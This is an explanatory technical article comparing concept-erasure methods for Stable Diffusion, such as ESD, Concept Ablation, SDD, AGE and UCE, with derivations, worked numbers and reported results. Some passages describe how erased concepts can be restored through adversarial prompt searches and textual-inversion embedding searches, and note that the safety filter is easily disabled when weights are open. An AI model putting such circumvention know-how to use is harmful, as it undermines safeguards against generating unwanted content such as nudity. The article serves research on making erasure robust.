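# Comparing concept-erasure methods for diffusion models: negative-prompt losses, weight alignment and adversarial training

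## How a diffusion model turns text into an image, and what erasing a concept means

Concept erasure means editing a trained text-to-image model so that it stops producing one chosen thing, called the target concept, but still produces everything else. The target concept might be nudity, a particular painter's style or a class of object. Most of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, whose developers publicly released its weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model does) in 2022. They had trained it on a vast collection of web images that included adult material.

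Instead of erasing a concept, a developer can filter the training images and retrain the model. However, training the first version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 GPU hours, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, and filtering does not reliably work. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 test prompts through two versions of Stable Diffusion. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0, whose developers had filtered the training data, still produced 417. A developer can also add a filter that blanks out offending images, as Stable Diffusion's developers did, but users can easily disable it when the code and weights are open, as Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*.

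Erasure changes the model's weights. In *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) distinguish it from machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training examples. Nobody could list every image from which a model learned what nudity looks like, so erasure usually starts from the concept's name.

### From noise to picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program mixes random noise into an image, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide almost all of it. A neural network receives the noisy image and a number giving the noise level, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise. The network can separate noise from image only if its weights encode a good deal about what images look like, and everything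 the model can later generate comes from that information.

Generation works in reverse, starting from pure random noise. The network predicts the noise, a sampling program removes part of the predicted noise, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network. After a few dozen rounds (CompVis used 50 in its evaluations), the result is an image.

Diffusion is slow on full-size pictures. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues therefore moved the process into a compressed version of the image, called the latent, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). In Stable Diffusion, a 512 by 512 pixel colour picture, which contains 786,432 numbers, becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, or 16,384 in all.

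Three networks generate the image. The text encoder turns each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of a word) into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Stable Diffusion uses the pretrained text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. At every step, the U-Net predicts noise from the current latent, the step number and the text embeddings. The decoder runs once, at the end, and expands the finished latent into pixels. Most published comparisons of erasure methods use Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has this design.

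### Guidance, and negative prompts

A prompt fed in plainly has a rather loose hold on the picture. The standard way to tighten it comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They trained a single network both with and without a condition such as a class label, by blanking out the condition at random in some of the training examples. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 the condition is the prompt, and the developers blanked it 10% of the time. At each step of generation the U-Net then makes two predictions, a conditional one with the prompt and an unconditional one with an empty prompt, and the sampling program combines them:

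guided prediction = unconditional + α × (conditional − unconditional)

The term in brackets is the change the prompt makes to the prediction. When α is 1, the formula returns the conditional prediction, and when α is above 1, the result goes past that prediction in the same direction. CompVis' example code sets α to 7.5. If the U-Net predicts 0.20 for one of the 16,384 numbers with the empty prompt and 0.30 with the real one, guidance gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional, so their w is α − 1. They found that stronger guidance improves individual images but reduces the variety among them.

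A negative prompt describes what the user does not want, and it works through the same arithmetic. Its prediction takes the place of the empty prompt's:

guided prediction = negative + α × (conditional − negative)

The result moves away from whatever the negative prompt describes. This substitution doesn't change the model's weights and, according to *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling* (2024), has become the default in many text-to-image models.

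Negative prompts are an unreliable way to keep a concept out, even when nobody is trying to get it back in. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, followed negative prompts through 30-step runs of Stable Diffusion 2. For nouns, the influence peaked around the fifth step, once the ordinary prompt had begun to lay out the scene. Their explanation is that the negative prompt deletes an object by cancelling the noise that would otherwise have formed it, and that the object stayed when the cancellation came late. They also found that, in some cases, a negative prompt active only in the first few steps made the unwanted object appear in a picture that would not otherwise have contained it.

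In *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) describe a failure that follows from the formula. If a prompt leads the U-Net to nearly the same prediction as the negative prompt, the bracket shrinks towards zero and leaves the negative prompt's prediction, which is what the user wanted to avoid. In the example above, a negative prediction of 0.30 would make the bracket zero and the guided prediction 0.30. This can happen even if the prompt doesn't name the concept. Jain and colleagues measured the gap between the two predictions for benign prompts and for a published set of adversarial ones, and the gap was smaller for the adversarial prompts at every stage of generation.

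A more basic difficulty for anyone who publishes weights is that negative prompts leave the weights unchanged. In Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, which sets out the sampling loop as code, guidance is a single line in the sampling program, between the U-Net's output and the next denoising step. Anyone who has the weights can run a program without a negative prompt and get the original model with all its abilities. ESD, the fine-tuning method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, instead builds negative guidance into the weights by training the U-Net to output a prediction already pushed away from what the target concept's name adds.

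### Where the text enters

The U-Net is a stack of layers of several kinds, and the prompt enters through only one of them, cross-attention. At each position of the latent grid, a cross-attention layer computes a list of numbers called a query from the image features there. From each token's embedding c it computes two further lists, a key and a value:

k = W_k c  and  v = W_v c

W_k and W_v are matrices that training has fixed. The layer multiplies the query q by every key, and a function called softmax turns the products into positive weights that add up to one. The output at that position is the weighted sum of the values:

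output = softmax(q kᵀ / √d) v

Here d is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the products from getting too large. With the prompt "a car on a beach", positions where a car is forming would give most of their weight to the key for "car" and so receive mostly the value for "car". Roughly, W_k determines where a word affects the picture, and W_v determines what it adds there.

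Each cross-attention layer has its own pair of these matrices. The prompt affects the U-Net only through them, which makes them an attractive place to edit. UCE, the method of Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, calculates new weights for these matrices and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

The remaining layers take in only image features, and the decoder receives no text either. These layers include self-attention, where positions in the image exchange information. The prompt still affects them indirectly, because earlier cross-attention has already changed the features they receive. But they hold part of what the model needs to draw an object, whatever the prompt. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The contribution of cross-attention depended on the word, while self-attention contributed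 car features in both pictures.

An edit to W_k and W_v can break the link between a concept's name and its image while leaving most of the weights that produce the image unchanged. An edit to the other layers applies however the prompt is worded, but it is more likely to damage things that look similar.

### What an erased model has to do

A model with a concept erased should meet three requirements. First, it should no longer produce the concept on ordinary prompts, including prompts that never name it. Ordinary prompts are those written without searching for weaknesses in the edited model. The second requirement is preservation, which means the model should generate everything else as well as before. Third, the model should withstand inputs chosen to restore the concept. A model that produced a grey square for every prompt would meet the first and third requirements perfectly, so erasure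 results mean little without preservation results.

Researchers check the last demand with automated searches, which differ in what they can vary. A prompt search varies words, so it produces text that a user could type. UnlearnDiffAtk, a prompt search that appears in many of the comparisons, uses the edited diffusion model to guide the choice of words. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts such tests by the access they need. It lists others, including Ring-A-Bell, that work in the space of text embeddings without access to the diffusion model.

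An embedding search optimises the embeddings directly instead of looking for words. Every prompt corresponds to a list of embeddings, but most possible embeddings correspond to no prompt, so this kind of search has far more inputs to try than a search over prompts. The usual technique is textual inversion, which was designed to represent a new subject as a single artificial word, given a handful of pictures. Circumventing Concept Erasure (CCE) applies it to erased models. People with the weights can supply an optimised embedding, which isn't possible for those who can only type into a web page, so a successful embedding search is good evidence about what the U-Net can still draw and weaker evidence about what ordinary users could get out of it. Some tests also vary the random noise from which generation starts.

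Erasure is partial if the concept is absent on some inputs but returns on others, and complete if no tested input or context brings it back. Both terms depend on the tests used, so a model that counts as completely erased one year can count as partially erased the next if a better search finds an input that brings the concept back. Even complete erasure describes only the model's outputs. The model may have lost the ability to produce the concept, which is removal, or it may still have that ability but steer generation away from the concept, which is avoidance.

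### The measures and their weaknesses

Researchers usually use an image classifier to test whether an object has been erased. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each of ten object classes and recorded how often a standard classifier's top prediction matched the class named in the prompt. After an erasure, that share should fall for the erased class and hold steady for the other nine. Kim and Qi's "erasure success rate" is likewise the share of pictures in which the classifier still finds the concept, so, confusingly, a lower rate is better. The measure is reliable only if the classifier can recognize the object in the unedited model's pictures. For "cassette player", the classifier's prediction matched the prompt in just 15.6% of pictures before any editing, which leaves very little room to measure a drop.

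Nudity erasure is usually measured by running a detector called NudeNet on images the model generates from I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts from real users, many of which contain no explicit term. NudeNet counts exposed body parts by type, but it produces false positives. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues checked its detections of male genitalia by hand, they found that their own method and a rival method had removed male genitalia completely. Small remaining counts may therefore reflect the detector's errors as much as nudity in the images.

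Researchers commonly measure preservation in two ways, usually on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. One is the CLIP score, which uses CLIP to rate how well a picture matches its prompt, and higher is better. It is a crude measure. In the ESD experiments, real photographs scored 0.1561, lower than Stable Diffusion's pictures at 0.1592. The score can also miss changes in the pictures. When Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased fifty artists at once with UCE, the CLIP score barely moved (31.22, against 31.32 for the original model), while LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look, rose from 0.05 after one erasure to 0.22. The two groups evidently scale the CLIP score differently, so scores from different papers should not be compared.

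FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a large set of generated pictures with a large set of real ones. An image-recognition network summarises both sets, and the FID is the distance between the summaries, so lower is better. The result depends heavily on who computes it. For Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that adjusts guidance at generation time, the original developers reported FIDs of 16.90 and 18.76 at two strengths. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues got 18.71 and 25.29 at the same strengths. The gap at the second strength is larger than the difference between unedited Stable Diffusion (14.50) and their own method at its stronger setting (17.27). FID is therefore of some use for comparing methods within a single experiment, but of little use across experiments.

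The last measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts in which a detector finds the target concept in the picture. Detector errors affect this rate. More importantly, it depends on the search. A low rate may mean that the concept is hard to restore, or that the search was short, badly aimed or limited to words. A rate from a prompt search is weak evidence of what an embedding search would find, so the rate should be reported with the name of the test.

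### Three places to intervene

Erasure methods differ in what they change, and one family changes the training target. These methods fine-tune the model, meaning they briefly continue its training in small steps, so that it produces a different output for the target concept. In Kim and Qi's general form, the edited model's noise prediction for the target concept should match the original model's prediction for a harmless stand-in, called the anchor. The anchor can be "art" in place of a painter's name, for instance, or the empty prompt. ESD instead aims at a negatively guided prediction, so its loss is a negative-prompt loss.

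Another family of methods, called weight alignment, solves for the weights directly. UCE's objective is to find matrices W_k and W_v that turn the target concept's embedding into the output the old matrices gave for the anchor. This objective has nearly the same form as the previous one, but it applies to the output of a single matrix rather than the whole U-Net. Because a matrix only multiplies and adds its inputs, the best weights can be calculated in one step, without training.

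Adversarial training changes the inputs used for erasure. It alternates between searching for inputs that restore the target concept and training the model further to erase the concept on those inputs. AdvUnlearn, the main example, also uses a retain set, a collection of prompts on which the edited model must keep matching the original.

The families are easy to combine because the target, the way of computing weights and the inputs can be chosen separately. RECE adds a search for adversarial embeddings to UCE-style closed-form editing. According to Xie and colleagues, AdvUnlearn uses ESD's loss, adds the retain set, and edits the text encoder instead of the U-Net, which ESD edits. A difference between the scores of ESD and AdvUnlearn could therefore come from the adversarial inputs, the retain set or the change of component, and the two scores alone are not enough to separate these effects.

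## Fine-tuning toward a negatively guided prediction

ESD needs only the target concept's name to build negative guidance into the U-Net. Gandikota and colleagues used no training images, because the original model can already generate the concept and so can supply the signal for erasing it.

### From a ratio of probabilities to a loss

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model produces picture x, and let P(c|x) be the probability, according to the same model, that concept c describes that picture. Gandikota and colleagues wanted a new model whose pictures follow

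P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. The more clearly a picture shows the concept, the rarer the division makes it. Suppose the concept fits one picture with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.01. The formula multiplies the odds of getting the second picture rather than the first by 90 at η = 1, and by 729,000 at η = 3. If the concept fits a third picture with probability 0.0001, the formula also raises the odds of getting that picture rather than the second by a factor of 100 at η = 1, although neither is likely to show the concept. The formula therefore has no natural stopping point and keeps favouring pictures that are as unlike the concept as possible.

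Nobody can compute these probabilities for whole pictures, but a diffusion model does provide their gradients. Bayes' rule gives P(c|x) = P(x|c) P(c) / P(x). Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

log P_new(x) = log P(x) − η [log P(x|c) + log P(c) − log P(x)] + constant

The next step is to differentiate with respect to x. The constant and log P(c) don't depend on x, so they vanish:

∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − η [∇log P(x|c) − ∇log P(x)]

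These gradients, called scores, point in the direction in which a small change makes the picture more probable. For noisy pictures, a result known as Tweedie's formula ties the score to the noise: the score is the predicted noise with its sign reversed, divided by the noise level. Since every term scales in the same way, noise predictions can stand in for the scores. If x_t is a picture at noise level t and ε* is the original model's prediction, the training target is

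target = ε*(x_t) − η [ε*(x_t, c) − ε*(x_t)]

This is the classifier-free guidance formula with −η in place of α. The loss is the squared distance between this target and the prediction ε_θ of the copy under training:

L = ‖ε_θ(x_t, c) − target‖²

The argument is less rigorous than the algebra in two places. First, the ratio describes finished pictures, but the loss applies it separately at each noise level. Reweighting noisy pictures doesn't generally give the same distribution as reweighting clean ones and then adding noise. Second, and more importantly, P_new isn't conditioned on a prompt. It describes everything the new model produces, whereas the loss constrains only the copy's prediction when the prompt is c.

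### One training step

Training starts with two identical copies of the U-Net, one of which stays frozen. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The program picks a noise level. Starting from pure noise, the copy under training denoises with the concept's name as its prompt until it reaches that level. The result is a partly denoised picture, x_t.
2. The frozen model predicts the noise in x_t twice, once with the concept's name and once with an empty prompt.
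3. The program combines the two predictions into the training target.
4. The copy predicts the noise in x_t with the concept's name, and a gradient update adjusts its weights to bring that prediction closer to the target.

Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps, using one image in each. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that this takes about an hour on a single Nvidia 3090 graphics card.

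The pictures in the first step come from the copy that is losing the concept, so there is probably less of the concept to work on later in training. This may be one reason longer training helps so little. When Kim and colleagues continued ESD to 2,000 steps, the pictures hardly changed after the first 1,000, and some explicit detail remained.

### A worked example

Take two of the 16,384 numbers that the U-Net predicts. Suppose the frozen model predicts (0.2, 0.1) with the empty prompt and (0.5, −0.1) with the concept's name, so that the name adds (0.3, −0.2). At η = 1, the target subtracts that amount from the unconditional prediction:

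(0.2, 0.1) − (0.3, −0.2) = (−0.1, 0.3)

During generation, guidance then magnifies whatever the prompt adds. With α = 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is

(0.2, 0.1) + 7.5 × (0.3, −0.2) = (2.45, −1.4)

If the copy has learned its target exactly and its unconditional prediction hasn't changed, the concept's name now adds (−0.3, 0.2), and the guided prediction becomes

(0.2, 0.1) + 7.5 × (−0.3, 0.2) = (−2.05, 1.6)

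The concept's name now acts as a negative prompt. Using the name as a negative prompt in the original model, with an empty ordinary prompt, would give nearly the same result, (−1.75, 1.4).

The assumption that the unconditional prediction stays fixed is only an approximation. Hong, Lee and Woo (2023) point out in *All but One* that the conditional and unconditional predictions come from the same weights, so a change to one can move the other. ESD's loss doesn't keep the unconditional prediction fixed, and any drift in it affects pictures of everything else. With α at 7.5, the guidance formula multiplies the unconditional prediction by −6.5. If one of its numbers drifts by 0.1 while the prediction for an unrelated prompt stays the same, the guided prediction for that prompt moves by 0.65 in the opposite direction. Hong and colleagues therefore trained only the difference between the two predictions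 and added a penalty for drift in the unconditional one. In their sample pictures, ESD altered the layout and content of scenes before it erased the concept well.

### Which layers to train

The loss doesn't specify which weights to train, and Gandikota and colleagues defined two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains all the other layers of the U-Net. A number at the end of the name gives the value of η, so ESD-u-3 is ESD-u with η = 3.

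Since only cross-attention receives the text, the choice of which layers to fine-tune affects how much the erasure depends on the prompt naming the concept. In the experiments, ESD-x removed Van Gogh's style mainly from prompts that named him, while ESD-u also removed parts of it from pictures in other artists' styles. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommended ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which a model may produce even when the prompt contains no explicit words.

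The paper's own measurements support that advice. On the sexual category of the I2P prompts, its combined classifier gave an average probability of unsafe content of 0.35 for the original model and 0.16 for ESD-u at η = 1. ESD-x, the cross-attention version, did worse than ESD-u, at 0.23, even with triple the strength (η = 3).

Kim and colleagues found the reverse. They generated 5,000 pictures from short prompts that mentioned a body but not nudity, and a detector flagged 74.18% of the original model's pictures. With both versions at η = 3, it flagged 43.30% for ESD-u and 14.32% for ESD-x. The difference in prompts may explain the disagreement. The word "body" probably has an embedding related to that of "nudity", which would let an edit to cross-attention carry over, while many I2P prompts contain no related words for such an edit to affect. Neither group tested this explanation. The better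 choice of layers depends on the prompts that people will use, so it can't be determined from a single benchmark.

### Results from 2023

Gandikota and colleagues tested object erasure by training ten ESD-u models, one to erase each of the ten Imagenette classes. On average, a classifier recognised the erased class in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%. Its accuracy on the nine classes that were not erased also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

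Results varied widely between classes. Erasing "French horn" cut accuracy on that class from 99.6% to 0.4%, but accuracy on the other classes also dropped, from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" cut accuracy on that class only from 73.8% to 54.2%. ESD sometimes erases only the features that most distinguish a concept. In the church pictures, the model had often removed the crosses but left the building, and in the parachute pictures it had removed the ribs of the canopy.

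For nudity, ESD-u at η = 1 reduced the number of I2P pictures with detected body parts by 83%, from 796 to 134. Its FID on COCO captions was 13.68, slightly better than the original model's 14.50. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the score improved because COCO is a curated collection without nudity.

Raising η erased more but cost more elsewhere:

| η | Reduction in nudity | Reduction in accuracy on ordinary objects |
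|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising η from 3 to 10 reduced nudity by another four percentage points but more than doubled the damage to objects. This fits the formula, in which a larger η keeps moving the prediction away from the concept even after the concept has become unlikely.

No classifier could reliably recognise the styles of living artists, so Gandikota and colleagues asked thirteen participants to give about 170 ratings each. Participants saw five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a sixth picture was by the same person. Genuine works scored 3.85 on average, and the original model's imitations scored 3.21, about the same as real works by similar artists (3.16). The imitations scored 1.12 after ESD-x erased the artist, compared with 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 with an ordinary negative prompt.

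The participants also rated imitations of artists whose styles the edit was not meant to change. These scored 2.92 with ESD-x, 2.50 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.44 with a negative prompt. ESD-x thus removed more of the intended style and preserved the others better. However, the panel had only thirteen people, and the prompts named the artists, which is the case ESD-x handles best.

### Replacing repulsion with a destination

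ESD's loss pushes the prediction away from the concept without specifying what should appear instead. Several other methods also fine-tune with a squared-difference loss, but move the prediction toward a specified target, called the anchor.

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had the developer choose a broader or similar concept, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat or plain "painting" for Van Gogh. Their method, Concept Ablation, makes the prediction for the target concept match the prediction for the anchor:

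L = ‖ε_θ(x_t, target concept) − ε_θ(x_t, anchor)‖

Kumari and colleagues derived this loss by minimising the difference between the distributions of pictures the two prompts produce, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gradient flows only through the first term, so training moves the target concept towards the anchor and not the other way round. The training pictures also differ from ESD's. They generated 1,000 pictures of the anchor with the original model, added noise to them and paired them with prompts that named the target concept. A further loss term keeps the anchor intact, since the words "Grumpy Cat" include "cat".

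Kim and colleagues' method, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD), uses the empty prompt as the anchor:

L = ‖ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t)‖²

Again, only the first term receives a gradient. SDD spares the developer from choosing a broader concept to replace the erased one, which can be awkward for concepts like nudity or violence that have no obvious replacement. SDD also maintains a second model whose weights are a slowly moving average of the trained copy's. This averaged model generates the training pictures, and the developer keeps it as the final model. It loses the concept more slowly, so its pictures show the concept for longer than ESD's do.

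To see the difference in the earlier example, suppose an anchor's prediction has the illustrative value (0.4, 0.1) and the unconditional prediction is still (0.2, 0.1).

| Model | Prediction for the concept's name | After guidance at 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.5, −0.1) | (2.45, −1.4) |
| ESD, η = 1 | (−0.1, 0.3) | (−2.05, 1.6) |
| Concept Ablation | (0.4, 0.1) | (1.7, 0.1) |
| SDD | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) |

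Guidance magnifies ESD's reversal of the concept. With Concept Ablation, it strengthens the anchor concept as it would any prompted concept, and with SDD it has nothing to magnify.

Concept Ablation took about five minutes per concept and could also stop a model from reproducing particular training images. On eight prompts that had led Stable Diffusion to produce near-copies of training images, it cut the average share of near-copies from 60.1% to 0.3%. Kumari and colleagues found that a narrower anchor (British Shorthair cat) and a wider one (the cat family, Felidae) both worked for Grumpy Cat. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024) later found that the method performed less well when the target concept was far from the anchor. The two findings are compatible, since both alternative anchors for Grumpy Cat were still cats.

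The detector flagged 1.68% of SDD's pictures on the body prompts, compared with 14.32% for the better ESD version. The comparison is somewhat biased towards SDD, because Kim and colleagues chose 1,500 training steps after watching results on prompts for three of the fifty countries used in the final test, which covered the largest economies. SDD scored slightly worse than ESD-x on preservation, with an FID of 15.4 against 13.8 and an LPIPS distance from the original pictures of 0.180 against 0.159.

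The gap was wider when Kim and colleagues erased twenty harmful concepts together. The detector then flagged 47.38% of ESD-x's pictures on the body prompts and 12.62% of SDD's. They attribute this to the way repulsion from many concepts at once can cancel out, which moving every concept toward the same target avoids. For example, if one concept adds (0.3, −0.2) and another adds (−0.3, 0.2), moving away from both leaves the prediction unchanged.

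### Choosing the destination automatically

Using a fixed anchor such as the empty prompt may do more damage than necessary. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* with 25 object classes in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles. They erased one class at a time and generated 500 pictures of every class.

When the anchor was the empty prompt, erasing a class mostly harmed closely related classes. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, degraded images of other dogs but not of most vehicles and instruments. The exceptions were bell cotes (small rooftop shelters for bells) and oboes, which the original model already drew poorly and which got worse after almost any erasure.

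Bui and colleagues then compared anchors for the same erasure. A synonym did the least damage but also erased the least. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. A general category such as "dog", the kind of anchor Concept Ablation favours, still hurt related breeds and erased somewhat less well than other choices. A close sibling, such as the Clumber spaniel for the English springer, gave the best preservation.

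Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for such an anchor during training. For a target concept e and a candidate anchor a, the loss is

L = ‖ε_θ(e) − ε*(a)‖² + λ ‖ε_θ(a) − ε*(a)‖²

The first term moves the target concept to the anchor. The second keeps the anchor as it was in the original model. At every step, AGE first adjusts the anchor to increase this loss, then adjusts the model to reduce it. A synonym of the target would give a small first term, so the search tends to move away from synonyms. The second term is large for concepts that the edit is damaging, usually close relatives of the target, so the search tends to find those and the model then learns to preserve them. The anchor can be a weighted mixture of up to 100 nearby concepts. Adversarial training alternates in a similar way, but it searches for inputs rather than anchors.

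AGE's main gain is in preservation. Bui and colleagues erased five Imagenette classes at once and measured accuracy on the other five:

| Model | Erased classes not recognised | Accuracy on preserved classes | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.0% | 78.0% | 16.1 |
| ESD | 95.5% | 41.2% | 17.9 |
| Concept Ablation | 98.4% | 44.2% | 16.6 |
| AGE | 98.1% | 73.6% | 16.1 |

All three methods erased the classes almost equally well, but only AGE kept most of the other classes. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, AGE's advantage over ESD on the preserved classes was smaller (62.5% against 53.5%), and results varied widely with the set of erased classes.

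AGE erased nudity modestly better than ESD. At the detector's middle threshold, 1.53% of AGE's I2P pictures showed exposed body parts, compared with 2.36% of ESD's, or roughly 72 and 111 of 4,703 pictures. At the most sensitive threshold, the rates were nearly equal, at 5.06% and 5.32%. Concept Ablation's rate at the middle threshold was 9.27%, which fits Kim and colleagues' point that nudity has no obvious broader concept to replace it. AGE also had the best FID of the three, at 14.20, compared with 17.14 for ESD and 20.76 for Concept Ablation.

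### What the loss leaves open

A low ESD loss means that the copy's predictions for one prompt are close to their targets. In principle, a program could reach zero loss by returning the targets for that exact prompt and running the original model on every other input. Fine-tuning a neural network doesn't normally produce such a narrow edit, because different prompts share the same weights. But the loss doesn't control how far the edit spreads, so the edit may miss other descriptions of the concept or damage unrelated concepts. The derivation describes a model that rarely produces the concept at all, so the loss is a heuristic that relies on the edit generalising from one prompt to the rest.

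Changing the destination doesn't remove this difficulty. Concept Ablation trains on a few hundred prompts instead of one, but after Kumari and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh's style, the model still produced his *Starry Night* when prompted with its title. They could erase the painting separately once they noticed the problem. AGE protects more neighbouring concepts, but its loss also constrains the target concept only through the text chosen for erasure.

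Gandikota and colleagues tested whether erasure spreads beyond the wording of the erased prompt. They used ESD-x to erase five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, none of which contained its name, and then prompted for the tower by name. The original model produced it in 79 of 100 pictures, and the edited models in 38 on average. They concluded that ESD responds to meaning and doesn't overfit to particular words. The result partly supports this conclusion, since the tower appeared about half as often after erasure but was not eliminated.

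Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *CRCE*, using twenty kinds of object. After ESD-x had erased an object's name, the object was still recognisable in 3.33% of pictures made with that name, but in 39.92% of those made with synonyms and related expressions. The original model's figures were 83.33% and 91.60%. Xue and colleagues then extended the ESD loss to cover a list of such expressions generated by a language model, and to preserve a list of neighbouring concepts. Recognition fell to 12.81% on the expressions used in training and 26.31% on held-out expressions. Adding prompts to the loss evidently helps, even with prompts outside the list, but the coverage is still incomplete.

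These limits bear on the strongest claim in the 2023 ESD paper, which says in its abstract that the method removes concepts permanently and that a user can't circumvent it even with access to the weights. The introduction says only that users can't easily do so. It's true that ESD, unlike a safety filter or a negative prompt, leaves no separate part that a user could switch off. But the experiments measured what the edited models generated from ordinary prompts. They included no embedding search and no attempt to train the concept back in, so they couldn't establish that someone with the weights would fail to recover the concept.

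Kumari and colleagues made no such promise in their paper, which appeared the same month. They wrote that Concept Ablation doesn't stop someone with full access to the weights from reintroducing the concept, and that they couldn't rule out someone doing so by optimising only the prompt. Two years later, Bui and colleagues described fine-tuned models in general, including ESD, as still susceptible to textual inversion.

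## Solving for new cross-attention weights

Fine-tuning needs many small steps because a noise prediction depends on the U-Net's weights in a complicated way. Weight alignment avoids those steps by working on keys and values, each of which is just a matrix times an embedding.

TIME, a 2023 method by Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, changes a model's default assumptions by solving for new cross-attention weights. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues use the example of roses, which the model usually draws red. The developer supplies a source prompt ("a pack of roses") and a destination prompt ("a pack of blue roses"), and TIME alters the key and value matrices so that the first prompt gives roughly the output of the second. UCE applies this to erasure, with the target concept as the source and the anchor as the destination, and adds a list of concepts to preserve.

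### The least-squares problem

Let c_i be the embedding of a target concept and c_i* the embedding of its anchor. The old matrix turns the anchor into v_i* = W_old c_i*, and this is the output the target concept should now have. TIME looks for the matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + λ ‖W − W_old‖²

The first term measures how far the target concepts still are from their anchors. The second adds up the squared changes to every entry of the matrix, and λ sets how much those changes count. This penalty treats all directions in the embedding space alike, so it doesn't specifically protect concepts that resemble the edited one. For example, an edit that makes generated doctors female may do the same to generated teachers.

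UCE therefore adds up the errors over two lists, the concepts to erase (E) and the concepts to preserve (P):

Σ_E ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero:

Σ_E (W c_i − v_i*) c_iᵀ + Σ_P (W c_j − W_old c_j) c_jᵀ = 0

Moving the terms without W to the other side and multiplying by an inverse gives the solution:

W = (Σ_E v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

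The inverse exists only if the embeddings on the two lists together span the whole embedding space. Each concept adds at most one direction, and an embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, so lists with fewer than 768 concepts in total cannot span the space. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add every coordinate axis to the preserve list. If that list contains only the axes, weighted by λ, the formula reduces to TIME's.

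The same calculation runs separately for W_k and W_v. The new W_k makes the target concept's name affect the parts of the image that the anchor would have affected, and the new W_v makes it add the anchor's content there. If only W_k changed, the name would still add the target concept's content, but in different places. Gandikota and colleagues used anchors such as "art" for artists and the empty prompt for nudity. If a name has several tokens, UCE matches its last token to the anchor's last token.

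The edit is fast because it needs only text embeddings. It doesn't generate images or run the U-Net, and the 768 by 768 matrix it inverts is the same for every layer. Gandikota and colleagues report that it takes under a minute. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports only a few seconds on an Nvidia 3090, while ESD takes about an hour on the same card.

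### A two-dimensional illustration

The following example uses invented embeddings of two numbers each. Let W_old be the identity matrix, so that every output at first equals its input. The target concept is (1, 0), its anchor is (0, 1), and the preserve list contains only (0.6, 0.8). Two independent embeddings already span a two-dimensional space, so the coordinate axes aren't needed, and the solution meets both demands exactly:

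| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

The target concept (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), and (0.6, 0.8) still gives (0.6, 0.8). TIME's formula with λ = 0.1 would turn the target concept into (0.09, 0.91), which is nearly as good, but it would also change (0.6, 0.8) to (0.05, 1.35).

The new matrix turns (0.8, 0.6), a nearby embedding that is on neither list, into (0.45, 0.95). The first number, which is the part it shares with the target concept, falls from 0.8 to 0.45, so more than half of that part remains. This means the erasure is incomplete if (0.8, 0.6) is a synonym of the target concept, but if it is a separate concept that the developer wanted to keep, the edit has damaged it.

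Adding (0.8, 0.6) to the preserve list doesn't solve the problem. A two-by-two matrix can't satisfy all three constraints at once, so least squares spreads the error among them. The target concept moves to (0.07, 0.93), close to its anchor, but the two preserved concepts nearly swap places, with (0.6, 0.8) moving to (0.76, 0.64) and (0.8, 0.6) to (0.59, 0.81).

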